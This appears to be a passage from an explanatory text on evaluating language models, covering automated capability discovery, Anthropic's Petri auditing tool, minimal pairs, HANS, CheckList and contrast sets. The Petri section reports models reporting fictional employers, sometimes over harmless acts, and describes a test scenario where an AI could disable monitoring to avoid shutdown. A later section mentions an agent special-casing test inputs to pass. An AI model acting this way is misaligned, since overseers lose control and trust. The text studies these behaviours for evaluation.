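Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that machine learning researchers often present exploratory work as confirmatory. They define confirmatory research as testing pre-existing hypotheses, usually with a design fixed in advance, and exploratory research as open-ended work that produces hypotheses for later study. A typical machine learning paper introduces a new method and shows that it beats older ones on several datasets. The inventors usually pick the datasets, know their own method much better than its competitors, and have an incentive to publish a win, so the comparison only resembles a confirmatory test of whether the new method is better. Herrmann and colleagues cite a comparison of methods for predicting survival times in which almost any method, even a simple baseline, could reach almost any rank, depending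 on the choice of datasets, metric and way of averaging.

Herrmann and colleagues want more replications and more comparisons of existing methods by researchers who know all of them about equally well. They also want journals and conferences to accept work that is openly labelled as exploratory. One of their examples of good exploratory research is the study of rebuilt test sets by Recht and colleagues, although that study also tested a definite prediction about tuning. Herrmann and colleagues accept such mixtures because they see exploratory and confirmatory research as two ends of a continuum.

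Using fresh data is not enough to make a study fully confirmatory. Herrmann and colleagues point out that nobody has defined the population from which benchmark datasets come, so confirming an ability on new questions of one kind gives no statistical basis for extending the result to other kinds.

### Exploration by other models

A person can read only so many outputs, so researchers have started to use language models to explore other models' behaviour. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), one model, the "scientist", tests another, the "subject". The scientist receives a random sample of tasks from an archive and writes a new task as a short program, with instructions for the subject and a scoring method. It then compares the task with its nearest neighbours in the archive and discards it if it is too similar. The subject attempts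 each remaining task. Code checks the answer if only one is correct, and otherwise a language model judges it. The system logs a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and a failure if it consistently fails. It then adds the task to the archive and repeats the process.

With GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, as both scientist and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks at about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues that the researchers could not find online. When asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each one and replace "dog" with "cat", it completed the first two steps but not the third. About a fifth of the scientist's proposals were still new at the end, so the search had not exhausted what GPT-4o could do. The proportion of tasks solved is a poor guide to accuracy in use, because the scientist adjusts the difficulty of its tasks to the subject.

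People who checked the results for Lu and colleagues considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, which suggests that about 100 of the 1,330 were not. The automatic scores largely agreed with human judgements, with an F1 score of 0.86 (1 would be perfect). But the automatic judge was somewhat too generous, and agreement was lower on the tasks that people rated very difficult. Surprising successes on hard tasks are therefore the findings that most need a human check. One success that Lu and colleagues highlight is doubtful. Given three views of a solid, GPT-4o described a square pyramid 3 units high from base to apex, with a total height of 5 units. Both heights can be right only if the pyramid stands on a block 2 units tall, which the answer doesn't mention.

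Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a tool for exploring how models behave in longer simulated situations, particularly whether they deceive users or evade oversight. A researcher describes a scenario in plain English. In one, a hospital's AI system reviews a patient's case and learns from a memo that administrators will shut down systems that recommend expensive treatments. It also has access to a file that can switch off the monitoring. An "auditor" model then simulates the rest of the hospital, including the administrator's messages and the contents of files. If an approach leads nowhere, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A "judge" model scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, such as deception of the user, and cites passages as evidence. The researcher reads the most interesting transcripts and revises the scenario.

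Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models from several companies, and some models tried to report wrongdoing by the fictional organisations they worked for. Researchers read transcripts from one of these models, Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 3.7, and identified four factors that might encourage this behaviour. They then ran a controlled test on several models, varying each factor separately. Three factors had substantial effects: how much freedom the model had to act, whether the organisation's leaders were involved, and whether there was any wrongdoing at all. The fourth factor, dramatic hints such as a remark that regulators must not find out, had a measurable effect only on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1. If the researchers had only read the transcripts, they might have concluded that such hints affect models in general.

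Models sometimes reported their organisation even for dumping clean water into the ocean, which the documents explicitly described as safe. Anthropic takes this as supporting the idea that models are playing a part in what looks like a story. But the scenario also contained messages about keeping the dumping quiet, so the models may have treated secrecy as a sign of guilt.

The follow-up tests still relied on a model as judge, so errors in judging could affect both stages. To look for bias, Anthropic ran the main survey with all 25 combinations of five models as auditor and judge. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models, including itself, as less misaligned than the other judges did. When a judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Anthropic warns that the scores are rarely meaningful in absolute terms, since many of the scenarios don't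 try to provoke the behaviour a given dimension measures. Researchers can use a high deception score to find transcripts worth reading, but not to estimate how often users will be deceived.

Automation makes the problem of the forty abilities larger, because scoring 14 models on 36 dimensions gives 504 averages in which to find something striking. It also makes the problem easier to correct, because the software can save every attempt, including the uninteresting ones, and a reader with the full logs can count the checks that a human explorer would have forgotten.

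The logs also have to record missing judgements. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes an attempt to make Petri's scenarios more realistic. Two models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, rated the auditor's behaviour in 893 transcripts. Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of them, mostly on hacking or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined only nine. When one rating was missing, the researchers used the other alone, so ratings on these subjects depended more often on a single model.

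## What a controlled test of a hypothesis supports

Anthropic's researchers moved from exploring to testing a hypothesis when they varied four features of a scenario one at a time to see which made models more likely to report wrongdoing. Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, have long worked this way. They can't inspect the rule a speaker follows, so they choose sentences for which rival accounts of that rule predict different responses. Researchers who apply the method to neural networks argue that a well-designed experiment on outputs can rule out an account of what a model responds to, whatever happens inside it.

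Researchers who study animal behaviour have a principle that they should not credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain its behaviour. *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) traces this principle to C. Lloyd Morgan. For a language model, it means looking for the simplest shortcut that would give the same answers, and then for inputs on which that shortcut would fail.

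### Separating two rules

A controlled test needs two rules, stated precisely enough that each gives an answer for every input. In the earlier example of the judge and the actor, rule A is to work out who did what to whom, and rule B is the word-overlap shortcut. The tester then looks for inputs on which the rules give different answers. Given the premise "The lawyer was visited by the doctors", "The doctors visited the lawyer" follows under both rules, but "The lawyer visited the doctors" follows only under rule B.

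These two hypotheses form a minimal pair. They have the same premise, words and length, and differ only in word order. If the model accepts one and rejects the other, word order must be the cause. That result excludes rule B and every other account on which the model uses only what the two inputs share, such as their vocabulary or subject matter, including accounts the tester never considered. The result from one pair could still be a fluke, so the tester repeats the comparison with other nouns and verbs.

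Suppose the tester writes ten items like "The lawyer visited the doctors", for which rule A predicts "not entailed" and rule B predicts "entailed". Suppose also that a model following either rule slips at random on 5% of items, and that its slips are independent. The model gives rule A's answer nine times out of ten. Each answer that fits A is 0.95/0.05, or 19, times as likely under A as under B, and the one answer that fits B is 19 times as likely under B. The likelihood ratio for all ten answers is

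19⁹ / 19 = 19⁸ ≈ 17 billion

in favour of A. Someone who began by thinking rule B a million times more likely should now favour A by about 17,000 to one. By contrast, a thousand ordinary test items on which the rules agree would leave the odds where they started, because each answer is equally likely under both.

The ratio depends on the assumptions. If models get 20% of items wrong by mistake, the ratio falls to 4⁸, or about 66,000. If all ten items use the same verb, and the model handles that verb unusually, the ten answers may provide little more evidence than one.

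The more serious limit is that the test can't distinguish between rules that predict the same answers, and more items of the same kind wouldn't change that. Rule C, for example, outputs "not entailed" whenever the premise is in the passive. It predicts the same ten answers as rule A, so the likelihood ratio between A and C is exactly 1. The test therefore provides no evidence against rule C, although it has all but eliminated rule B. Adding the other half of each minimal pair would expose C, because C wrongly rejects "The doctors visited the lawyer". But even the full pairs can't expose a rule that accepts a hypothesis only if its two nouns come in the opposite order from the premise's. That rule goes wrong only when the premise is active, so the tester would have to think of including an active premise to detect it.

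### The keys to the cabinet

English verbs agree with their subjects, so "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" takes "are" even though the nearest noun before the verb, "cabinet", is singular. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) used this fact to distinguish between two rules that a network might learn, which are to make the verb agree with its subject or with the most recent noun. The rules give the same verb form in most sentences, because the verb often comes straight after its subject.

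They took about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia and cut each one off just before a present-tense verb. They used 9% of the sentences to train a small LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which reads a sentence one word at a time, to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. They kept 90% for testing so that even rare constructions would be well represented. The network made errors on only 0.83% of the test sentences. For comparison, they trained another network that saw only the common nouns, in order, and its error rate was still only 4.2%. A network could therefore score about 96% on an ordinary held-out test without seeing any verbs, prepositions or other clues to sentence structure.

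The two networks differed far more on sentences in which the last noun before the verb did not match the subject in number. The most-recent-noun rule gets all of these sentences wrong. The full network got 6.5% wrong when the subject was singular and 5.4% when it was plural, while the noun-only network got 46.4% wrong. With four misleading nouns between subject and verb, the full network's error rate was 17.6%, and the noun-only networks' error rates were as high as 84%. The full network had therefore not simply learned to copy the number of the most recent noun.

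The network did rely heavily on small grammatical words. In sentences such as "The landmarks that this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill", the word "that" signals the start of a clause with its own subject. When such sentences contained one misleading noun, the network made errors on 9.9% of those with "that" and 25% of those without it. The sentences came from Wikipedia and were not matched pairs, so other differences between them may account for part of the gap.

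Linzen and colleagues got worse results from networks trained only to predict the next word. Google's language model, then one of the best, preferred the wrong verb form in 28.5% of sampled sentences with one misleading noun. They concluded that next-word prediction was not enough for learning agreement. Later results count against that conclusion. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reports that six more recent language models average 94.4% on subject-verb agreement across 28 languages. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one covers only sentences with a misleading noun.

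### Three suspected shortcuts

The best-known controlled test of NLI models is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built it to test for three shortcuts, each a special case of the one before. They suspected models would learn these shortcuts because cases that support each one greatly outnumber cases that contradict it in the MNLI training data, so training does little to discourage them.

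| Shortcut | Accepts as entailed | Item on which it fails | MNLI cases for and against | BERT's accuracy on such items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from the premise's words | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors | 2,158 and 261 | 16% |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of the premise's words | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced | 1,274 and 72 | 4% |
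| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept | 1,004 and 58 | 16% |

The accuracies in the table are averages of the case-by-case results that McCoy and colleagues published. For each shortcut, they wrote five sentence templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. Each template produced 1,000 items, for a total of 30,000. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis for being absurd, as it could with "The book read the student". They used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, so that no model would fail merely because it had never been trained on, say, "believed" followed by a clause.

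The HANS study tested four models with different designs. One ignores word order, one reads words in sequence, one uses a grammatical analysis of the sentence, and the fourth is BERT, which scored 84% on ordinary MNLI items. All four were nearly perfect on the HANS items where the answer is entailment. On the rest they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing between the two labels would give 50%. A score so far below chance means the models systematically made the same error.

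McCoy and colleagues also tested people on a sample of the items to check whether they were just hard. Three linguists averaged 97%. Crowd workers averaged 76%, but they did about equally well on items where entailment was the correct answer (75%) and on those where it was not (77%). The models' errors were almost entirely on items where entailment was wrong, which difficulty alone would not explain.

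These results refute the claim that the four models apply the correct rule to such sentences. They are less conclusive about which wrong rule the models follow. In every HANS item, the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, so the lexical overlap shortcut always predicts entailment. A habit of answering "entailment" to any short, plain sentence about doctors and lawyers would produce the same answers. The models' MNLI scores show that the models don't answer "entailment" to everything, but the scores don't rule out a habit confined to sentences like these. Items with the same vocabulary but little overlap between premise and hypothesis, such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" followed by "The artist slept", would distinguish this habit from the overlap shortcut.

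BERT didn't always follow the plain overlap rule either. It correctly rejected 39% of items such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", followed by "The actor saw the doctor", whereas a model that followed the rule would reject none of them.

A later experiment in the same paper produced a real case of rule C. McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT with HANS-like items added to its training data, but withheld some types. In one version, the added items included many passive premises, none of which entailed its hypothesis. BERT then got every item wrong in which a passive premise did entail its hypothesis. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat a passive premise as a sign of non-entailment. A tester who had tried only reversed passives would probably have concluded that retraining had taught BERT to work out who did what to whom.

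BERT still fails HANS after ordinary fine-tuning. *UNMASK* (2026) reports accuracies of 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the items that each of the three shortcuts gets wrong, though the first figure varied widely between training runs. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), models fine-tuned in the usual way labelled 94.7% of HANS items as entailment, although only half of the items are entailments. These are specialised models fine-tuned on an NLI dataset, so their results don't predict how a large general-purpose model would do.

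*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) describes a cruder control on large models, which deletes all the nouns from NLI items and measures how much of the score remains. On MNLI, GPT-4o kept 56% of its margin above chance and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49%. A model that relied on what the sentences were about should have lost more. But the remaining verbs and negations still carry legitimate information, so these percentages don't estimate how often the models take shortcuts. The deletion also changed which answers the models favoured. GPT-4o gave its most frequent answer to 65% of the items, up from 38%. The 56% and 49% are corrected for such biases. On raw accuracy, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would appear to keep only 22% of its margin.

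### Cues that minimal pairs leave in

Recent language models do well on most minimal pairs. Güven and colleagues tested them on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation or something similar nearby. "She does not drink milk anymore" is good English, but most speakers would reject "She drinks milk anymore". A model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the good sentence. Their collection has 12,866 pairs in 33 languages. Google's Gemma-3-27B averaged 97.9% across the languages, and all twelve multilingual models exceeded 98% on English.

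Part of this success may come from a cue that the pairs don't control for. Deleting "not" also changes the short sequences of words around it, and some of these are much more common than others. To test how many pairs this cue alone could solve, Güven and colleagues trained a 5-gram model, which uses only sequences of up to five words. It got 63% of the pairs right. The twelve multilingual models averaged 94.5% on those pairs and 87.7% on the rest.

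The 87.7% is better evidence that the models have learned the grammatical rule, because a model relying on the same short sequences would have got those pairs wrong. The gap between the two groups of pairs was 13.1 points for the smallest Gemma model and 2.8 for the largest. Güven and colleagues recommend that every benchmark of this kind report such a baseline. Like the noun-only network in the agreement study, it measures how well a system can score when it can't be following the rule.

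Minimal pairs can also lack the contrast they are supposed to test. When speakers of 17 languages reviewed samples of pairs, they found the intended contrast missing in 9.6% of their judgements. For English the figure was 30%, often because the altered sentence was acceptable on another reading. The samples deliberately included pairs on which models had strong preferences, so these figures don't give the error rate of the whole collection. Güven and colleagues corrected or discarded the faulty pairs, which could have penalised a model for correct judgements.

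### Reading probabilities or asking a question

A tester can compare the probabilities that a model assigns to "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote the phrase in a prompt and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on six models. Measuring probabilities generally gave results as good as or better than prompting. The less a prompt resembled ordinary next-word prediction, the less its results agreed with the probabilities.

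Asking a model about a sentence tests both whether it favours the right form and whether it can report on the sentence. Hu and Levy therefore argue that a wrong answer is not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the grammatical rule. They cite linguists who had drawn broad conclusions about language models from prompts of this kind. Hu and Levy tested models from 2022 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at answering questions about sentences. Testers may still have to rely on such questions, because companies often hide the probabilities their models assign to words. OpenAI, for example, withdrew access to the probabilities of arbitrary words for one of its models.

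### Right in both wordings

A tester can measure how wording affects a model's answers by asking each question in two different wordings. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) does this with an ordering task. The model reads a shuffled list of statements, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", that together place people in a line. It then says whether one named person is in front of another. The matched version reverses some statements, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", and reshuffles the list, but the right answer stays the same. The number of people ranges from 4 to 1,024, while the logical rule never changes.

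Each pair of answers has three possible outcomes. Let R be the proportion of pairs on which the model is right both times, D the proportion on which it is wrong both times, and U the proportion on which it is right only once. Then

R + D + U = 1

average accuracy = R + U/2

consistency = R + D

With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original versions correctly. It answered both versions correctly in only 56.8% of pairs, neither in 10.5%, and just one in 32.7%. Given its accuracy on each version, it would have answered both correctly in about 53% of pairs if its answers to the two had been unrelated. Whether it answered one wording correctly therefore did little to predict its answer to the other.

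Accuracy can also stay about the same when many individual answers change. GPT-5-mini scored 70% on the original versions and 72% on the matched ones, but out of about 1,800 pairs, 278 answers went from right to wrong and 314 from wrong to right.

Consistency alone is no better a measure than accuracy alone. A model that always answered "yes" would be perfectly consistent and right half the time. With eight people, the small model Qwen3.5-9B gave matching answers to about three quarters of the pairs. Across all lengths, though, its consistency was no higher than expected by chance given its preference for one answer.

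Kim and Kim (2026) argue in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* that a model's behaviour should stay stable under changes that don't matter and respond to changes that do. Rewording the statements should not change the answer, but reversing who stands in front of whom should reverse it. Both kinds of test are needed, because a model that ignored its input would pass every stability test, and a model that reacted to any change could pass many sensitivity tests.

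The choice of words changed which model was more accurate. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original versions fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, partly because it now answered "yes" 78% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 81.4% to 86.2%.

Letting a model reason at length before answering removed most of these failures. GPT-5.4 on its highest reasoning setting was consistent on 99.4% of pairs with up to 1,024 people. In a separate test with 2,048 people, it got 94% of the original versions right but only 65% of the matched ones. That test also presented the statements differently, so the problems' length may not be the only cause of the gap.

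The near-perfect scores still don't show that the model follows the order from person to person along the line. Every question is about the two people at the ends, and each of them appears in only one statement. If Amy is at one end and the statement about her puts her in front of Bob, she must be at the front, so the model can answer from that statement alone. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this shortcut. Paired scoring on these items cannot expose it, because it gives the right answer to every question in both wordings. Questions about two people in the middle of the line could expose it, because each of them has neighbours on both sides.

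### How an agent gets its result

An agent is a system that takes a series of actions, such as browsing a website or editing code. Controlled tests of agents have to examine more than the result, because agents can reach the same result by very different strategies. Cherep and colleagues give the example of two agents that fix a bug and are judged by whether the code passes a set of tests. One writes special cases for the inputs in those tests, while the other repairs the underlying fault. Both pass, but only the repair can be expected to work on other inputs. Similarly, two customer-service agents may get the same satisfaction rating, one by resolving complaints and the other by giving everyone a refund.

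Cherep and colleagues define what a test of strategy has to do. Let M be the usual measure of success and φ the property of interest, such as whether an agent solves problems or buys customers off. If two agents A and B have M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B), then M does not identify φ. A behavioural test adds another measure, T, taken from the agents' actions, such that

φ(A) ≠ φ(B) implies T(A) ≠ T(B)

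The definition requires T to differ whenever the strategies differ, but lets T differ for other reasons too. A complete recording of everything each agent did could therefore meet it without showing which differences matter. For the bug-fixing programs, Cherep and colleagues suggest measures such as the size of the edit or the complexity of the new code. These are only clues, since a good repair can be long and an edit that only handles a special case can be short. Running both programs on fresh inputs would be a more direct test.

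Changing the agent's surroundings brings the method closer to a minimal pair. In earlier work, Cherep and colleagues built a tool that alters web pages before a shopping agent sees them. They could change a product's price or rating, or add a nudge towards buying it, and observe whether the agent's choice changed. The agents were far more sensitive to all these changes than human shoppers. The researchers would not have learned this from a record of completed purchases, which contains no choices made under altered conditions.

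Cherep and colleagues argue that an agent's strategy is often the best evidence of what results it will produce in new conditions, so strategy matters even to critics who care only about results. They would keep success scores where those already measure the property of interest, and they regard research on models' internals as complementary to their own.

The same approach can test whether an agent learns from its mistakes. Kim and Kim describe two systems that fail at first and later find the right answer, one by working out what was wrong with its earlier attempt and the other by generating new attempts until one succeeds. To tell them apart, a tester can give both the same limited number of attempts and supply evidence against one part of the plan. A system that revises its plan should change that part and keep the rest, while one that starts afresh may change anything. Kim and Kim claim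 only that such a targeted change is stronger evidence of revision than a single success, because different internal mechanisms could still produce the same changes.

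## What a failure on a challenge set supports

Suppose a model labels every pair of sentences correctly except those where both sentences contain a negation, which it always gets wrong. About 4% of the pairs in MultiNLI are of this kind, so the model would score around 96% on a standard test. The model has a single fault that any user can trigger, but a reader who saw only the score would probably assume its errors were scattered. Challenge sets are meant to expose faults of this kind.

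Finding such a fault doesn't show that it matters. Belinkov and Glass point out that whether a system should handle specially chosen cases depends on one's goals, and they suggest comparing it with people on the same task. Misreading a few negations is tolerable in a program that sorts film reviews but not in one that reads medical notes, because many important medical findings are negative, such as "no sign of infection".

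### Test suites and Winograd schemas

The test suites of the 1990s covered grammatical constructions systematically, with close control over what each sentence contained. They also included ungrammatical sentences, which a system should reject. According to Belinkov and Glass, these suites then fell out of favour for about two decades, perhaps because researchers turned to large-scale scoring of statistical systems. Recent challenge sets tend to focus on a few phenomena and use ungrammatical sentences less.

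In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd schema challenge as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" means the suitcase. Grammar doesn't help and the other words stay the same, so Levesque expected that a machine would need to know something about objects and containers. He later made a similar point with the question "Could a crocodile run a steeplechase?" Hardly anyone had written about this, but a person can work out the answer from the length of a crocodile's legs and the height of the fences.

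By 2020 the best language models got about 90% of the Winograd schemas right. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had developed the challenge with Levesque, later co-wrote a review in which they declared it defeated but doubted that the models had acquired common sense. The failures of earlier systems were easier to interpret than this success, because they refuted any claim that those systems could resolve pronouns as people do.

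### Three types of test in CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy*, the CheckList paper, offers a routine for writing hard items. The tester draws a grid with abilities down the side, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and three types of test across the top. A minimum functionality test is a set of short, simple inputs with known answers, like a unit test for one small part of a program. In an invariance test, the tester changes the input in a way that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another. In a directional expectation test, the change should move the answer in a particular direction. For instance, adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline should not make the tweet seem more positive. Invariance and directional tests don't need an answer key, because the tester only compares the model's outputs before and after the change.

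The CheckList paper tested products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that label text as positive, negative or neutral. "The food is not poor" should be labelled positive or neutral. Google's product failed on 54.2% of sentences like this, Amazon's on 29.4% and Microsoft's on 18.8%. When the negation came at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", all three failed at least 90% of the time.

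A model's accuracy on the held-out items that contain a negation may not reveal such faults. The researchers trained BERT on film reviews and found that it got 91.5% of these items right, which made up about 18% of the held-out set. Yet it failed 84.8% of the sentences with a negation at the end. Natural reviews probably contain other clues that let a model reach the right verdict without handling the negation.

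Varying one detail can also show that a fault is narrower than it looks. The researchers gave a question-answering version of BERT passages such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was the doctor. The model wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When the woman was not the doctor, it wrongly picked her only 3.2% of the time. For "secretary" the pattern reversed, and the model wrongly picked the woman 60.5% of the time and the man 4.0%. Trouble with negation alone would not produce this difference.

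These failure rates don't estimate how often the products go wrong in use, because the researchers published a selection of tests with high failure rates, and hundreds of sentences from one template may all fail for the same reason. The tests still helped developers. Microsoft's team already had in-house tests for problems such as negation, but in a session of about five hours with CheckList it found many bugs it hadn't known about.

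### Small edits that change the answer

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) start from existing test items instead of templates. An expert, ideally someone who built the dataset, edits an item slightly, usually so that the right answer changes. For example, if a sentence correctly says that a photograph shows two chow dogs, changing "two" to "three" or "dogs" to "cats" makes it false. The edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets the original and every edited version right.

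Shortcuts fail on the edited items because the edits leave most of each item in place. In SNLI, for example, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in entailment items, so a model can rule out entailment whenever one appears. This rule also works on ordinary held-out items, which have the same gap. If an expert keeps the word but edits the rest so that the hypothesis follows from the premise, the rule gives the wrong answer. Gardner and colleagues wrote their edits without consulting a model's answers so that the sets, unlike adversarial tests, would not be tailored to one model's faults.

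Researchers built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. Scores fell by 4.6 to 25.7 points. To check whether the new items were simply harder, the researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets, each answering only items they had not written.

| Dataset and task | Model, original and edited | People, original and edited | Model's consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
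| IMDb: is a film review favourable? | 93.8 and 84.2 | 94.3 and 93.9 | 77.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM: does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 and 85.7 | 91.5 and 90.3 | 78.8% |
| Quoref: questions that depend on whom a phrase refers to | 70.5 and 55.4 | 95.2 and 88.4 | 29.9% |
| ROPES: applying a described cause to a new situation | 47.7 and 32.5 | 76.0 and 73.0 | 17.6% |

The human scores rule out greater difficulty as the main reason for the model's drop on IMDb. They are less decisive for Quoref, where human scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1. The human samples could be as small as 100 items, so the human scores are uncertain by several points.

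The IMDb figures also suggest that the model's errors came mostly from giving both reviews in a set the same verdict. Each set contains an original review and an edited version whose correct verdict is the opposite. If the model's overall accuracy of 93.8% also holds for the reviews that the experts edited, it almost never got both reviews in a set wrong. In about 22% of sets, then, it got one right and the other wrong, which means the edit did not change its verdict.

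A more extreme case came from a parser, a program that works out which words in a sentence belong together. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" describes the talks. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. The parser scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark, but it attached the phrase correctly in both sentences for only 17.3% of 150 such pairs. It almost always attached the phrase to the same word, regardless of the phrase's meaning.

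### Irrelevant passages and reworded sums

The models in those studies now seem small, but a similar before-and-after comparison still finds large effects. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 language models 60 problems in graduate microeconomics, with and without a red herring, a passage of typically 37 words that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. The models answered 58.7% of the clean problems correctly, and the red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 points (95% interval roughly 7 to 18). Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse, and the other hardly changed. Models that reason at length by default lost about as much accuracy as models that cannot. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but did not detectably reduce the loss from the red herring. On average, the models also rated the problems with red herrings as easier than the clean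 ones.

A second model agreed with the grading model on 97.6% of a sample of answers. Akimitsu keeps the problems private, which prevents models from memorising them but makes it harder for others to check that the added passages are irrelevant. The design has no version with an equally long passage on an obviously unrelated subject, so it can't separate the effect of misleading content from that of extra length. Akimitsu wanted to distinguish models that recall a familiar pattern from models that construct an answer. The 12-point loss doesn't show which kind a model is, because a student who constructs every answer from first principles may also be misled by irrelevant material.

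Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, made much smaller changes to 677 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They either changed the characters' names or rewrote numbers, for example "$5" as "5 dollars". Mistral-7B went from a right answer to a wrong one on 45.1% of the problems, Llama-3-8B on 33.5% and Qwen2.5-7B on 28.8%. Rewriting numbers caused more failures than changing names, with rates of 63.1% and 27.3% respectively for Mistral-7B.

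These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are little evidence about the best current systems. Han and colleagues counted only answers that changed from right to wrong, and any that changed from wrong to right would make the net loss smaller. The effect is large for a change in notation, so the models may have got the arithmetic right and only the answer format wrong, for example by writing "5 dollars" where the software expected "5".

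### Retraining on a few challenge items

A failure on a challenge set may be caused by the model, its training data, or the test. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) proposed a way to tell these causes apart. The tester starts with a model that does well on an ordinary test set and badly on a challenge set, fine-tunes it on a small number of challenge items, and scores it again on fresh items from both sets.

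If the model now does well on both the original and challenge sets, the original training data probably lacked something that the model could easily learn. If neither score changes, Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the model, which could not adapt even with help. If the score on the original set falls, the challenge items conflict with the original data. For example, one set may favour a particular answer or contain a shortcut that fails on the other.

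They applied the method to five of the NLI stress tests by Naik and colleagues, using two models, and to a reading test that adds a misleading sentence to the end of each passage.

| Challenge | Challenge score after retraining | Original score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| "And true is true" added to the hypothesis | Almost recovers | Holds |
| "And false is not true" added to the hypothesis | Almost recovers | Holds |
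| Spelling errors | Hardly moves | Holds |
| "And true is true" added five times to the premise | Hardly moves | Holds |
| Reasoning about numbers | Recovers fully | Falls |
| Misleading sentence added to a passage | Recovers by about 60% | Falls |

For the first two challenges, one of the models, ESIM, needed only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of its original training set, to close over 90% of the gap. ESIM could therefore learn to ignore a tautology, even though it had failed the first test.

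The conclusion that the model is at fault is less certain, because a model that doesn't adapt to a few hundred examples might adapt to many more, and a different training method might work better. Liu and colleagues ruled out one simple explanation for ESIM's poor results on spelling errors, that it read whole words and so could not recognise misspelt ones. They added a component that read individual letters, and retraining still barely helped.

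The numerical results show how a test can be at fault. ESIM caught up on "numerical reasoning" after 100 examples, and Liu and colleagues doubted that a model could learn algebra so quickly. They found that three simple rules were enough to score over 80%. About 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the label "neutral", so labelling all of them "neutral" would get a third of the test right. The model did fail the test at first, but its later improvement was not evidence that it had learned to reason about numbers.

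Retraining can also harm a more recent kind of model. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) describes RoBERTa models that judge whether statements follow from a table of facts. After retraining on 100 to 300 altered examples, the models did better on the hard altered items but worse on the original tests. A model following the intended rule should have done well on both.

### BERT and negation

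The MoNLI results are a good test of the method because BERT failed almost completely on the negated pairs. After training on SNLI, it scored 90.8% on SNLI's own test items and 94.4% on the MoNLI pairs without negation, such as "Pizza was served" and "Food was served", but only 2.2% on the negated pairs. These scores alone do not show that BERT could not learn how negation works.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, first looked at the training data. Only 38 items in SNLI have a negation in both sentences, so a model can succeed on SNLI without learning that negation reverses entailment. They then added MultiNLI, which has about 18,000 such items, but the results hardly changed, so the shortage of negations was not the whole explanation. They suggest that even these items may not require the reversal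 that MoNLI tests.

Next they retrained the models on some of MoNLI's 1,202 negated pairs and tested them on others that used different substituted words. If "plants" and "flowers" were substituted in the retraining pairs, for example, neither was substituted in the test pairs, so memorising the right answer for each pair of words would not help. BERT's accuracy on the negated pairs rose from 2.2% to 90.0%, while its SNLI score stayed almost the same, at 90.5%. By the standard of Liu and colleagues, the original failure came from a gap in the training data.

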